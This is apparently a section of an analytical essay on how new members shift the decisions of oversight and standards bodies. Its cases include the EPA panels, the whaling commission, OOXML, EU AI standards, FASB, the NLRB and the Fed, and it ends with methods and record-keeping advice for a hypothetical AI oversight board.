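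In most of the bodies discussed so far, whoever appoints the members cannot change the mandate alone. Several statutes mention ACIP, but Congress left its charter to the health secretary, who also chooses its members. The secretary can therefore rewrite the qualifications that members must have, so those requirements only weakly limit whom the secretary can appoint.

### The EPA's science panels

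The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also takes advice from outside scientists, mainly through its Science Advisory Board and a smaller committee on clean air. New administrations of both parties have reshaped these panels three times since 2017.

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, who ran the EPA under Trump, barred scientists who held its research grants from its advisory committees. Pruitt said the rule would protect against conflicts of interest. But it excluded many university researchers and had no equivalent for industry scientists, so a requirement that looked neutral changed who could serve. In 2020 the First Circuit held in Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler that courts could review the directive for fair balance. Another appeals court found the same year that the EPA had not properly justified the directive.

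In March 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's EPA administrator, dismissed every member of both panels and invited new applications. Two of the dismissed members, Stanley Young and Louis Anthony Cox, sued, arguing that the new panels were unbalanced because they had no members from industry. In February 2022 a federal judge in Washington refused to block the panels while the case continued. In January 2025, days after Trump returned to office, the EPA again dismissed every member of both panels.

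The EPA cases suggest that a written rule about who may serve is easier to challenge than a series of appointments, a point the government makes in the vaccine case. Pruitt's directive was a single document that excluded a whole class of scientists as soon as he issued it, and a court could cancel it without removing anyone. Kennedy issued no such rule and instead chose members over seven months. But under this distinction, an appointer can make a policy harder to challenge by leaving it unwritten.

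### Can courts judge balance without choosing the members?

Murphy tried to avoid choosing members. The plaintiffs wanted him to ban the committee from meeting, while the government wanted him to suspend only as many people as necessary to restore balance. He thought the government's proposal would make him "select-by-veto" a different committee. If he had suspended only the nine members whose expertise he found lacking, he would have in effect selected the six who remained. He therefore suspended all 13 and left the department to start again.

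This spared him from choosing, but it also covered four of the 13 members whom he had not found unqualified. The committee stopped working, which a partial suspension might have avoided. He also still had to read each member's biography to reach his conclusion, and the government objects to that practice.

A court could instead leave the members in place and suspend only their recommendations, as the government suggests. That would keep judges out of personnel decisions, but the unbalanced committee would go on meeting, and its opponents would have to challenge each recommendation after the CDC had adopted it. A court could also review only whether the agency advertised the seats, applied its published criteria and gave reasons. Judges are used to such procedural questions, but an appointer who wants members with a particular philosophy can follow every step and still choose the same people.

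Parliament could make the courts' task easier by defining the seats more precisely. Congress did this for the EPA's clean air committee, whose seven members must include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air pollution agency. A judge can check whether members meet those requirements without weighing their opinions, but successive administrations were still free to replace all seven. The AI board's statute might reserve two seats for people who have tested advanced models and one for a specialist in power grids. The minister could not then give those seats to an unqualified friend, but could still appoint a qualified tester who thinks a 5 per cent risk is reasonable.

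## Standards committees that outsiders can join

A statute can reserve seats for qualified people only if someone appoints the members, and on many standards committees no one does. Companies, campaign groups and countries join by applying, paying a fee or signing a treaty, so anyone who wants a different decision can bring in more voters without waiting for a vacancy.

Suppose the parliament replaces the seven-member AI board with a committee that any organisation may join. Of its 40 members, 21 want a risk limit of 1 per cent and 19 want 5 per cent. If three organisations that prefer 5 per cent join, the higher limit wins by 22 votes to 21 at the next meeting. Staggered terms don't protect an open committee, and neither does the limit on how far one appointment can move the median member, because many newcomers can join at once. Members who want the 1 per cent limit can recruit too, so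 the result may depend on which side can pay for more memberships.

Interested parties can also join as observers and sometimes become full members with a vote. Where a committee prefers consensus to voting, the people who write the first draft may have more influence than those who approve it.

### Whaling nations and their opponents

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) works under a 1946 convention whose preamble refers to conserving whale stocks so that the whaling industry can develop in an orderly way. Any nation can join by signing the convention (*2013 International Whaling Commission Fact Sheet*, 2013). Catch limits are set in a schedule, which the commission can change if three-quarters of the members voting agree.

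In July 1980 the commission voted on a ban on killing sperm whales. NZPA-Reuter's *I.W.C. rejects bid to ban sperm-whale hunt* gives the result as 14 in favour, six against and four abstentions. The ban failed because 70 per cent of the votes cast was not enough. Two years later, according to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*, the commission adopted a moratorium on all commercial whaling by 25 votes to seven, or 78 per cent, with five abstentions. The number of countries voting or abstaining had grown from 24 to 37.

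The two proposals were different, and some older members may have changed their minds in between, but the 1980 members could not have passed the moratorium on their own. The seven countries that opposed it (Japan, the Soviet Union, Norway, Iceland, South Korea, Peru and Brazil) were all members in 1980. A proposal with seven opponents needs 21 supporters, and the other 1980 members could have supplied at most 17. The moratorium therefore depended on newcomers, while the convention's wording stayed the same. It is also a fair example of conversion, since governments had founded the commission partly to benefit the whaling industry, and it suspended commercial whaling.

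Many pro-whaling countries also joined later. The campaigner Philip Lymbery counted six new pro-whaling members in 2005, and his coalition arrived at that year's meeting in Ulsan, South Korea, fearing a pro-whaling majority. Animal People's *Japan still killing whales, but moratorium holds* reports that the pro-whaling side left without any major success.

A bare majority would not have ended the moratorium anyway, because lifting it required a three-quarters vote, the same rule that had made it hard to adopt. By 2018 the commission had 89 members, so lifting the moratorium would take 67 votes if all of them voted. Japan asked that year to resume commercial whaling, but the commission rejected its request. Barnett (2018) reported in *Japan's commercial whaling bid rejected by IWC* that Japan's vice-minister for fisheries then threatened to withdraw from the commission.

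Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and now hunts whales commercially in its own coastal waters. Norway lodged a formal objection to the Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling and has hunted commercially since 1993. Iceland rejoined the Commission in 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium. The EIA, an environmental campaign group, considers all three to be ways around the ban.

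A country that leaves also gives up its vote. When the commission met in Lima in 2024, it passed a resolution on commercial whaling by 37 votes to 12. EIA's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling* notes that Norway was the only whaling country to vote against it, since Iceland abstained and Japan was no longer a member.

### Steel makers at a fire-safety meeting

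Recruits can also block a rule change that the existing members were about to make. The National Fire Protection Association, a private American body that had more than 31,500 members in the 1980s, publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law with little or no change. The code allowed builders to run electrical wires through steel tubing, or conduit. In 1980 a company called Indian Head proposed allowing plastic conduit too, and one of the association's expert panels agreed. The proposal then needed only a simple majority of the members present at the annual meeting.

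The U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) describes what followed. Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, met with other steel interests, and together they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied alone recruited 155, including a sales director's wife and staff from divisions that sold no electrical products. The steel group paid more than $100,000 in membership fees and expenses, or about $435 per voter. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. None of the recruits spoke against plastic conduit, and few had the documents they needed to follow the debate.

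The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted against it and everyone else would have voted the same way without them, it would have passed by 390 to 164. Few other cases come as close to showing how the old members would have decided on their own, because here they voted on the same question alongside the recruits.

Indian Head appealed to the association's board of directors, which replied that the steel group had circumvented the rules but not violated them. Indian Head then sued under the Sherman Act. The jury agreed that Allied had broken no association rule and accepted that Allied acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. That belief had some scientific basis, since burning plastic might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. But the jury also found that Allied had subverted the association's process and unreasonably restrained trade,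 and awarded $3.8 million, which the law triples.

Allied argued that it was immune from antitrust claims. In an earlier case, Noerr, the Court had held that companies may jointly lobby a government without facing such claims, and Allied compared packing the meeting to lobbying because governments were certain to adopt the code. The Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two. No government had given the association official authority, and its members included firms with a financial reason to keep rivals out. Allied could present evidence to the association and argue for its position, but it could not claim immunity for filling the meeting with voters who shared its financial interest.

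The ruling covers only cases in which a party with an economic interest helps make the decision, in a private association whose members trade in the market concerned. It dealt only with immunity and set no general rules for standards committees. Justice Byron White objected in dissent that people who help write safety codes would now risk antitrust suits.

The steel group's victory didn't last. The association approved plastic conduit for buildings of fewer than three storeys in the 1984 code and for all buildings in the 1987 code. People who join for a single meeting can win a vote, but a lasting change in how a body applies its rules needs members who keep attending.

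### Microsoft's document format

Recruitment is harder to trace when the voters are national bodies, each with its own committee that companies can join. Microsoft developed Office Open XML (OOXML), a file format for documents, spreadsheets and presentations. In December 2006 the industry association Ecma International submitted it for fast-track approval to JTC 1, the information technology committee of two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC.

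National standards bodies from 104 countries could vote, and the votes of the 41 that were "participating" members of JTC 1 counted separately. Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007) reproduces ISO's announcement of the first result, and ISO (2008) announced the second.

| Condition for approval | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 66.7% of participating members' votes in favour | 53% | 75% |
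| No more than 25% of all national votes against | 26% | 14% |

Microsoft's *Strong Global Support for Open XML as It Enters Final Phase* (2007) described the September defeat as 74 per cent support, from 51 national bodies. That figure is consistent with ISO's because it covers all the national bodies. Participating members voted 17 to 15 for the format, with nine abstentions, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft Reports Victory in Preliminary ISO Ballot for Office Open XML* (2007). These figures imply that the remaining national bodies voted for it by about 34 to three.

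EDRi's *OOXML* (2007) reported that an online petition against the format attracted more than 45,000 signatures. The signatures carried no weight in the ballot, but people could influence it by joining a national committee. In Sweden, a large group of companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the national committee just before it voted in favour. The Swedish Standards Institute then annulled the result because one participant had voted more than once, and Sweden abstained. Other critics watched for countries upgrading their status. Two days after the ballot closed, Leenaars wondered in *ooXML* (2007) how many more would join before the next meeting in February.

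Office Open XML passed in March 2008 because national bodies reconsidered their earlier votes, not because new countries joined. ISO reported 41 participating members in both that vote and the September 2007 vote. It attributed the change to a week-long meeting in Geneva that had dealt with the objections, which covered just over 1,000 issues. New members could still have changed a country's vote by joining its national committee after September, but ISO's totals would not show this.

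Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the approval of the Open XML standard. Their appeals failed to win enough support on the technical boards of ISO and IEC, according to Thomasnet's *ISO and IEC Members approve publishing of Open XML standard*.

The newcomers' effect on other work is clearer. Martin Bryan led a working group in SC 34, the JTC 1 subcommittee on document formats. In late 2007 he complained that countries that had joined only because of OOXML were ignoring the subcommittee's other ballots, and that several of those ballots had failed because too few members voted. Unlike the US vaccine committee, SC 34 ran short of voters after gaining members, because the newcomers raised the number of votes needed and then didn't vote.

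### Who votes on AI standards

SC 42, the international committee on AI standards, is another subcommittee of JTC 1. There too, national standards bodies that take on participating status vote on the committee's drafts. A company that wants influence joins its national committee and sends experts to the working groups. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) invited experts to work with their national bodies on a ballot about standards for AI system logs, which was due to open in November 2025.

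Two private European organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up JTC 21, a committee on AI standards, in 2021. National standards bodies hold the formal votes and appoint the experts who write the drafts. The committee's meeting in Stavanger in May 2025 involved more than 300 experts from 24 countries, with over 1,000 more in national committees, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025). Four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions follow the work, and the small-business group leads the working group on risk management. Seven officials from the European Commission, the EU's executive, are registered as non-voting observers.

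JTC 21's standards matter more than most because of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Once the EU's Official Journal has listed one of these standards, the law presumes that a company following it complies with the matching legal requirement. For example, the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the standard will define adequate oversight. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* notes that the standards organisations therefore have to make discretionary choices about fundamental rights as well as technical ones.

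According to The European Files, JTC 21 can adopt SC 42's standards where they fit. A choice by the international committee can therefore support European law. The Commission can prevent this. It examined ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and found it unsuitable for the AI Act's rules on quality management, partly because "risk" means different things in the standard and the Act.

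### Industry's share of the experts

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. In its reply, the European Commission said it had no official figures on how many experts come from industry. The committee's online platform lists the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants also may not reveal one another's affiliations without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

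The Commission instead cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness group, led by the European Trade Union Confederation, launched in March 2025. According to its results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. A trade union body has little reason to understate industry's share. But the "independents" could include consultants whose clients are technology companies, which is why the complainant wanted consultants to name their clients. A headcount also counts an expert who attends twice a year the same as one whose employer pays them to draft full time.

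The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026) but asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, a request announced two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Neither side has shown that a change in JTC 21's membership altered a particular draft. Outsiders would struggle to find such a case because they would need to know who the experts work for and what earlier drafts said, and CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with the bodies involved.

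### A smaller group to write the drafts

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. JTC 21 missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, partly because of its openness. Slides filed with the Council of the EU in 2025 list several difficulties, including the many experts who had joined without any experience of drafting standards and the time it takes to reach consensus.

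In October 2025 the boards that supervise the work adopted measures that CEN and CENELEC (2025) called exceptional and temporary. The boards asked JTC 21 to give six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts who were already active. Each draft would go to the working groups for information and final comments, then to a public enquiry, in which national bodies vote and anyone interested can comment. If the vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard without the usual second vote. Comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next edition.

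These measures change who writes a standard without changing who belongs to the committee. Suppose a draft says that a human must be able to stop a hiring system "where appropriate", and a consumer group wants to delete those two words. In an ordinary working group, the consumer group's expert can object while colleagues are still writing the sentence. Under the faster procedure, that expert may first see the sentence when the draft is nearly finished, and an objection in the enquiry might not change the published text. Somebody also has to choose the drafters, so a committee with open membership ends up with something close to an appointer.

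MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several key participants in the committee opposed the plan, and CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reported that some members feared it would undermine consensus. According to the ETUC newsletter, JTC 21's chair took experts' concerns into account when planning how to carry out the decision. CEN and CENELEC replied that they had consulted the groups representing consumers, workers and others, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone.

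Progress has still been slow. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an update of 21 October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, and the rest as in development. The new drafting group contributed little to the published standard, because an ordinary working group had unanimously agreed the draft on 14 October 2025, the day the boards began their meeting. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, partly because of the missing standards. Some of those rules will now apply from December 2027 and the rest from August 2028. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

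### The case for industry experts

The Commission defends industry's central role on practical grounds. Turning a legal requirement into a technical test takes people who know how companies build these systems, and a committee without industry members might write tests that nobody could run. Companies will also be the main users of the tests, and they can pay staff to attend meetings for years.

Firms' expertise is a good reason to include them, but not to let them outvote everyone else. Allied Tube's recruits added votes but no expertise to the debate over plastic conduit. Technical knowledge also can't settle the questions that matter most to the public. An engineer can measure how much more often a hiring system wrongly rejects qualified women than qualified men, but that measurement doesn't determine how large a gap the standard should allow. The engineer's employer may also have a financial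 interest in the answer.

The argument from time is even weaker, because how much time a group can spend at meetings depends largely on money. The EU gives the trade union confederation an average of €366,000 a year for its work on all standards, not just AI, and the consumer group €1.37 million. The Commission accepts that long procedures and the cost of taking part still make it hard for such groups to contribute.

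Defenders can also point out that the Commission reviews each finished standard before the Official Journal lists it, and that EU governments and the European Parliament can object afterwards. But the Commission says it cannot interfere in the technical content during drafting. It can reject a finished standard, as it did with the international standard on AI management, but after so many missed deadlines, each rejection would make companies wait even longer.

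The committee would lose little expertise by publishing its experts' employers and clients. The Commission resists disclosing minutes and working papers because it says this would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, but a list of affiliations would reveal none of the text that the two bodies sell.

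## Measuring the effect of new members

A public list of JTC 21's experts and their employers would show who had joined the committee, but not what difference they made. New members often arrive with a new government, which may also change a body's budget, staff and relevant laws. The cases and the known facts also change over time. Suppose the AI board approves 40 per cent of models under one government and 75 per cent under the next. The new members may be more lenient, but the applications or the staff's way of estimating risk may also have changed.

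To isolate the effect of new members, a researcher needs either old and new members who face the same cases or a change in membership unrelated to politics or events. Researchers have looked for such comparisons in accounting, labour law and interest rates.

### Bankers and fair value

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, writes the accounting rules for US companies under the authority of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its members have long disagreed about "fair value", an estimate of what an asset would sell for today. A company that paid $1 million for a building can report that cost, which anyone can check against the contract, or the building's fair value, which tells investors more but is easier to get wrong. Accountants describe this as a trade-off between the reliability of the cost and the relevance of the estimate.

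Allen and Ramanna (2013), in *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, asked whether members' backgrounds help to explain the growth of fair value. They collected 149 draft standards from 1973 to 2007, and data on the careers and politics of the 39 FASB members and 41 SEC commissioners who served in that period. They scored 908 letters that large audit firms had sent to the FASB about the drafts, to avoid grading the drafts themselves. The earlier in a letter a firm warned that a draft would reduce reliability, the higher the letter scored. A warning at word 100 of a 1,000-word letter scored 0.9, and a letter with no warning scored zero. They scored remarks that a draft would increase relevance separately, in the same way.

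Both scores were higher when more FASB members came from investment banking or investment management. If the share of such members rose by one standard deviation, the score for lost reliability rose by 74 per cent of its average, and the score for added relevance by 73 per cent. The result held when two research assistants who did not know the study's purpose graded the drafts instead. It also held when Allen and Ramanna left out each member in turn, so it does not depend on any one person.

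The percentages make the effects look larger than they are, because at least half of the letters scored zero and the averages were only 0.07 and 0.04. A bigger problem is that the FASB had no members from finance until about the mid-1990s and they held just under 30 per cent of the seats by 2007, so anything else that changed over those years could have produced the same pattern. Allen and Ramanna acknowledge that the growth of the financial industry may have put its veterans on the board, in which case the members were only part of a longer chain of causes.

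Their result on political parties depends on whether they control for members' careers. They used campaign donations to identify Democrats and Republicans on the FASB. When they looked at politics alone, boards with more Democratic donors seemed to favour reliability over relevance. When they added members' careers, the party effect disappeared and the effect of a career in finance remained. The two effects are hard to separate because Democratic donors were more common in the FASB's early years, when nobody on the board came from finance.

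### When an earlier reading selects later members

A later study, *The Ideological Homogenization of the FASB* (Chakravarthy, 2014), compared FASB members' votes with the views of the people they were supposed to represent. At the time, organisations of auditors, companies, investors and academics chose the trustees who chose the members. The study matched 762 votes on 152 standards with these organisations' letters about the drafts. For example, it compared an auditor's vote with the position of the auditors' professional body. It then split the members by whether the trustees chose them before or after December 1985, when the FASB finished its conceptual framework, a set of principles to guide future standards.

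| Share opposed to a standard | Members chosen before the framework | Members chosen after it |
|---|---|---|
| FASB members | 18.5% | 10.1% |
| Their sponsors | 21.2% | 30.7% |

The sponsors' opposition rose by 9.5 points while the members' opposition fell by 8.4. If the later standards had simply been less controversial, both should have fallen.

Three members from the earlier period stayed on the board after newcomers had become the majority. They cast ten of their 41 votes (24.4 per cent) against the later standards, compared with 9.7 per cent for the newcomers. A change in cases or facts cannot explain this gap, because both groups voted on the same proposals at the same meetings. The three had dissented only 15.5 per cent of the time in the earlier period, so they had not simply absorbed the newcomers' views. The comparison is limited, though, because the three cast so few votes.

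Chakravarthy does not think the newcomers started the change. Accountants disagreed about whether to define profit mainly through changes in what a company owns and owes, or by matching its sales with the costs of making them. The framework contained elements of both, and observers at the time thought it leaned only slightly toward the first approach, which tends to favour fair value. One survey had found that accountants preferred the matching approach by more than 11 to one. Chakravarthy argues that the FASB wanted its standards to be consistent, so its early interpretations of the framework became a settled view. The trustees then seem to have chosen members who already held that view.

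He found some evidence of this in letters that ten people signed for the sponsors before joining the FASB. On standards that increased relevance, the odds of a favourable letter were about five and a half times as high if a signatory later became a member in the newer period. But only 16 letters came from such people, and one person signed nine of them. The trustees work in private, so he could not observe their choices directly.

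If he is right, the old members' interpretation influenced the choice of new members, who then took that interpretation further than the old ones would have. Attributing the whole change to the newcomers would therefore overstate their effect. The peer-reviewed version, *Ideological diversity in standard setting* (2018), is more careful about motives and concludes only that the votes are consistent with less ideological diversity, to the extent that votes reflect members' ideologies.

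### The labour board

The US National Labor Relations Board settles disputes between employers, workers and unions. Presidents were known to appoint members who shared their attitude to unions, but it was less clear whether those members voted accordingly. Cooke and Gautschi modelled members' choices in selected cases from 1954 to 1977 in *Political Bias in NLRB Unfair Labor Practice Decisions* (1982), and concluded that the board's decisions depended heavily on "shifting political winds".

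Moe (1985), in *Control and Feedback in Economic Regulation*, considered a wider set of influences on the balance between business and labour. Presidents, congressional committees, courts, the board's staff, employers and unions, and the state of the economy all had significant effects. An election can change several of these at once, so a simple comparison of the board before and after the election would overstate the new members' effect.

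*The American System of Shared Powers* (Snyder and Weingast, 2000) uses the timing of vacancies for a more precise test. In its model, the president and the Senate bargain over a target policy and then pursue it by choosing the labour board's median member. They can act only when a term ends or a member resigns, so the model predicts which appointments will change policy and which will not. A general change in political mood would not match particular vacancies so closely. Snyder and Weingast examined every appointment from 1949 to 1988 and report that the results fit the theory "remarkably well". Cameron and Kastellec found far less support for similar models of Supreme Court appointments, so the labour board result may not carry over to other bodies.

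The most recent of these studies, Semet's *Political Decision-Making at the National Labor Relations Board* (2016), covers unfair-labour-practice decisions through the Clinton and George W. Bush years. Semet found that the decisions depended most on the members' partisan ideology and on the ruling of the administrative law judge who first heard the case. The study found no direct effect from Congress, the president or the appeals courts.

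This result can be consistent with Moe's, though it seems to contradict it, because an analysis that already accounts for the members' ideology would find no direct effect from a president who influences the board by choosing its members. The judge's ruling is also useful as a rough measure of how strong each case was. It is imperfect because these judges must follow the board's precedents, so their rulings change when the board's do.

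### The Federal Reserve

A president who wants different interest rates can pressure sitting members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee or appoint new ones. In 1993, economists compared these two routes by estimating how each member responded to the state of the economy. They concluded that appointments were the main source of partisan differences in monetary policy.

Using newer data, Cain reached a seemingly opposite result. In 646 projections from 2008 to 2019, governors did not project lower interest rates when the president belonged to the same party as the president who appointed them. Outside election years, their projections under a same-party president were 0.1 percentage points higher on average, with a margin of error that included zero.

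The two results are compatible because Cain compared each governor only with the same governor at other times. That test is good at detecting loyalty, but it cannot detect presidents choosing governors for their policy views. If a president appoints someone who has always preferred low rates and keeps preferring them under every later president, the test would find no effect, although the appointment may have lowered rates for years.

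Some evidence suggests that members' philosophies matter on this committee. The University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes a working paper that coded thousands of the reasons members gave for their preferred policies. Members mostly shared the same stated goals and information but disagreed about how strongly interest rates affect prices and output.

The committee's voting rota offers a cleaner test, because it changes who votes without a change in government or facts. All 12 regional Reserve Bank presidents attend meetings, but only five vote. New York always votes, and the other 11 share four votes in an annual rotation that Congress fixed in 1942. Fos and Xu (2025), in *When Do FOMC Voting Rights Affect Monetary Policy?*, studied 472 meetings from 1969 to 2019 and identified meetings where economic conditions in the voting districts affected the Fed's target rate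 but conditions in the other districts did not.

An earlier version from July 2024, *Do the Voting Rights of Federal Reserve Bank Presidents Matter?*, measures the effect when inflation differs widely between districts. When inflation in the voting districts was one standard deviation higher, the target rate rose by 0.10 to 0.13 percentage points, nearly half of the Fed's usual quarter-point step. This is the effect of the vote itself, because Reserve Bank presidents without a vote still speak at meetings. The effect comes from local economic conditions rather than the presidents' philosophies, but it shows that a committee's decisions can change with its voters even when its mandate and the national economy are the same.

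### Estimating positions from votes

A member's approval rate is a poor guide to how lenient they are, because it also depends on the cases they happened to judge. Statisticians deal with this by estimating the members' positions and the difficulty of the cases together. A basic version of the model is:

Probability that member i approves case j = F(bⱼ(θᵢ − cⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the member's leniency, cⱼ is the leniency at which a member is equally likely to approve or refuse the case, and bⱼ measures how sharply the case divides lenient members from strict ones. F is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability.

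Suppose b is 1 and the AI board considers a model with c = 0. A lenient member with θ = 1 has an 84 per cent chance of approving it, and a strict member with θ = −1 has a 16 per cent chance. For a riskier model with c = 1, the probabilities fall to 50 and 2 per cent, although neither member has changed. With enough votes, a computer can search for the member positions and case values that best fit the whole record.

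Martin-Quinn scores for Supreme Court justices also let each justice's θ move a little from one term to the next, so the scores can reflect gradual changes of mind.

The model can compare old and new members who never judged the same case only if some colleagues sat with both. If the member at θ = 0 served throughout, their votes link the two periods. There is no such link when an appointer replaces everyone at once, as happened on the US vaccine committee in 2025. The votes alone then don't show whether the new members are more lenient or their cases were easier. The comparison also fails if the colleagues who stayed all changed their views together.

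Unanimous votes are another difficulty, because they reveal little about how members differ. Cain cites figures showing that only 5.5 per cent of votes at the Fed are dissents. In *A Long History of FOMC Voting Behavior*, Chappell and McGregor learned more from these votes by combining them with economic forecasts. They assumed that each member's preferred interest rate is a personal starting point plus a response to forecasts of inflation, unemployment and growth. A vote for or against the committee's decision then helps to show whether that member wanted a higher or lower rate. They used this method to rank 84 members who served between 1966 and 1996 by their preference for low rates, allowing for the economic conditions each faced.

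Researchers can also avoid circular reasoning by classifying members using evidence from before they vote. RIETI, a Japanese research institute, published counts of the "hawks" and "doves" on the Fed's committee covering 1963 to 2015. The counts rely on how observers perceived each member before each meeting.

### Reversals, dissents and wording

Counting how often a body overrules its own decisions is simpler, but the count can mislead, as events at the labour board in 2026 show. By custom, the board overrules a precedent only if three members agree. From January it had two Republican members and one Democrat, so the Republicans did not overrule the most controversial precedents of the Biden years. The National Law Review reports that in one case they agreed to apply a precedent on remedies "in the absence of three-member majority to overrule it".

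The two members also used footnotes to name precedents they would reconsider once they had a third vote. UE's *Labor Board Set to Overturn Pro-Worker Decisions* (2026), from a union that opposes such changes, says that the journalist Matt Bruenig had identified 28 decisions. The third vote came on 7 August, when the Senate confirmed James Macy, according to Taft's *A New NLRB Majority* (2026). A count of reversals would have been zero until then, although the members had been announcing their views for months. Such a count also misses precedents that a body narrows without overruling.

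Earlier dissents can provide better evidence of how the old members would have decided a new case. If a new majority adopts a dissent's reasoning, the old majority had probably considered that argument and rejected it. This evidence is most useful when the facts are similar, since changed facts may have strengthened an argument that was weak five years ago.

The direction of dissents is also informative. Among FASB members from the earlier period who dissented on fair-value standards, three wanted more use of fair value, two wanted less, and the other 11 had different objections. Among the later dissenters, 11 wanted more and three wanted less. Chakravarthy found only one dissent on such standards from 1996 to 2007 that did not call for more fair value. On the AI board, an observer might notice that dissenters used to call a 1 per cent limit too strict and now call a 5 per cent limit too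 strict.

Software can compare the wording of decisions over many years, but wording doesn't always reveal views. Allen and Ramanna checked 54 of the auditors' letters by hand and found five in which an auditor had raised the issue without using the words their method searched for. Wording can also change for reasons unrelated to membership. In 1993 the Fed began publishing transcripts of its meetings with a five-year delay, and research that Cain cites found that members spoke differently afterwards. He therefore ran his transcript analyses separately for the years before the change.

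### Giving old and new members the same cases

An oversight body can measure the effect of new members better than outside researchers can, because it can ask old and new members to judge identical cases. The AI board might keep an archive of 100 past applications, each with the evidence members had on the day of the decision. It would remove the company's name and the original decision from each application, and every member would vote alone.

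A newcomer who judges a 2026 case in 2028 may know that similar models have since caused no accidents, which members could not have known in 2026. The board can reduce this problem by testing departing members and their successors during the departing members' last month, so that both have the same hindsight. It should also test the remaining members that month, and repeat the test at regular intervals to see whether their views have changed.

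Members might still recognise famous cases. They may also vote more boldly when the result has no effect, or more cautiously if they know they are being measured. Voting alone leaves out any influence members have on each other, so the board could have them discuss a second set of cases and vote again. These problems don't invalidate the comparison if old and new members face the same conditions, but the results will only approximate live decisions.

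### Splitting a change into its parts

Suppose an AI oversight body has five members, and each judges the same archived cases before and after two of them leave.

| Seat | Approved before | Approved after | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (new member) | 20% | 80% | +12 points |
| 2 (new member) | 30% | 90% | +12 points |
| 3 (same member) | 40% | 45% | +1 point |
| 4 (same member) | 50% | 55% | +1 point |
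| 5 (same member) | 60% | 65% | +1 point |
| Average | 40% | 67% | +27 points |

Each seat contributes a fifth of its own change to the average. Replacing two members accounts for 24 of the 27 points, and the other 3 come from changes of mind among the three who stayed.

Suppose that the average member's approval rate on live cases rose from 40 to 75 per cent over the same period. The archived cases account for 27 of these 35 points. The other 8 must have another cause, such as a change in the mix of cases. The body could check by asking the original five members, including the two who left, to judge a sample of recent applications. If they approve 48 per cent of these, compared with 40 per cent of the archived cases, easier applications probably account for the other 8 points.

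The 3 points from changed minds are harder to assign. If the newcomers persuaded their colleagues, those points count toward the effect of new members, which is then 27 rather than 24. If the colleagues had all read the same reassuring research, the points would have appeared even without new members. Notes of the discussions may help settle this, as may testing the three continuing members just before the newcomers arrive.

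The average also differs from what the body decides, because the body decides by majority. Suppose the members rank the applications by safety in the same order and differ only in how far down the list they would approve. The body approves whatever its median member approves, which is 40 per cent before the change and 65 per cent after it. Replacement alone would have moved the median to 60 per cent, so it accounts for 20 of the 25 percentage points. A report on such a test should give this calculation for the median, which determines what the body approves, as well as for the average across members.

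Small changes in a member's approval rate may also be due to chance. Suppose a member judges the same 100 cases twice and gives a different answer on ten of them for no particular reason. If each of those answers is equally likely to change in either direction, the approval rate will typically move by about 3 points. A 5-point rise in one member's rate is therefore weak evidence of an effect. A 5-point rise in each of three members' rates is stronger evidence, unless something else, such as a recent news story, affected all three.

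### Records an AI oversight body needs

Nobody can run these tests later unless the body has kept the right records from the start. It needs each member's votes and reasons, including votes on whether to take up a case, and the staff report exactly as members saw it, with the rulebook in force at the time. A company may withdraw or update a model within months, so the archive should also include the prompts, test results and settings that the staff used, and a copy of the model if the company allows it.

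Other records help to rule out false alarms, which are changes that look like the work of new members but have another cause.

| Possible false alarm | Example | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Different applications | Companies stop submitting their riskiest models | Applications, withdrawals and informal enquiries |
| A new method of estimating risk | Staff assume that customers will use a safety feature | Each version of the method, with its date |
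| New facts | A serious accident makes every member more cautious | The evidence available to members at each decision |
| A different voting rule or an empty seat | Approval now takes three votes, not four | The votes needed and the members present |
| New rules on publication | Members write more guarded reasons | Drafts, and the date the rules changed |

Companies will object to some of this, because test results can expose trade secrets and security flaws. Members may also fear that whoever can dismiss them will read their votes. The body could seal the full archive for some years, as the Fed does with its transcripts, and give independent researchers earlier access under confidentiality rules. The public would then learn about a shift late, so the body should publish at least the vote totals and a summary of its reasons straight away.

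Researchers can also find false shifts by testing many issues. Someone who compares old and new members on 20 issues, using the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, should expect about one "shift" by chance. Researchers can guard against this by naming the issues and the measure before they look at the votes.

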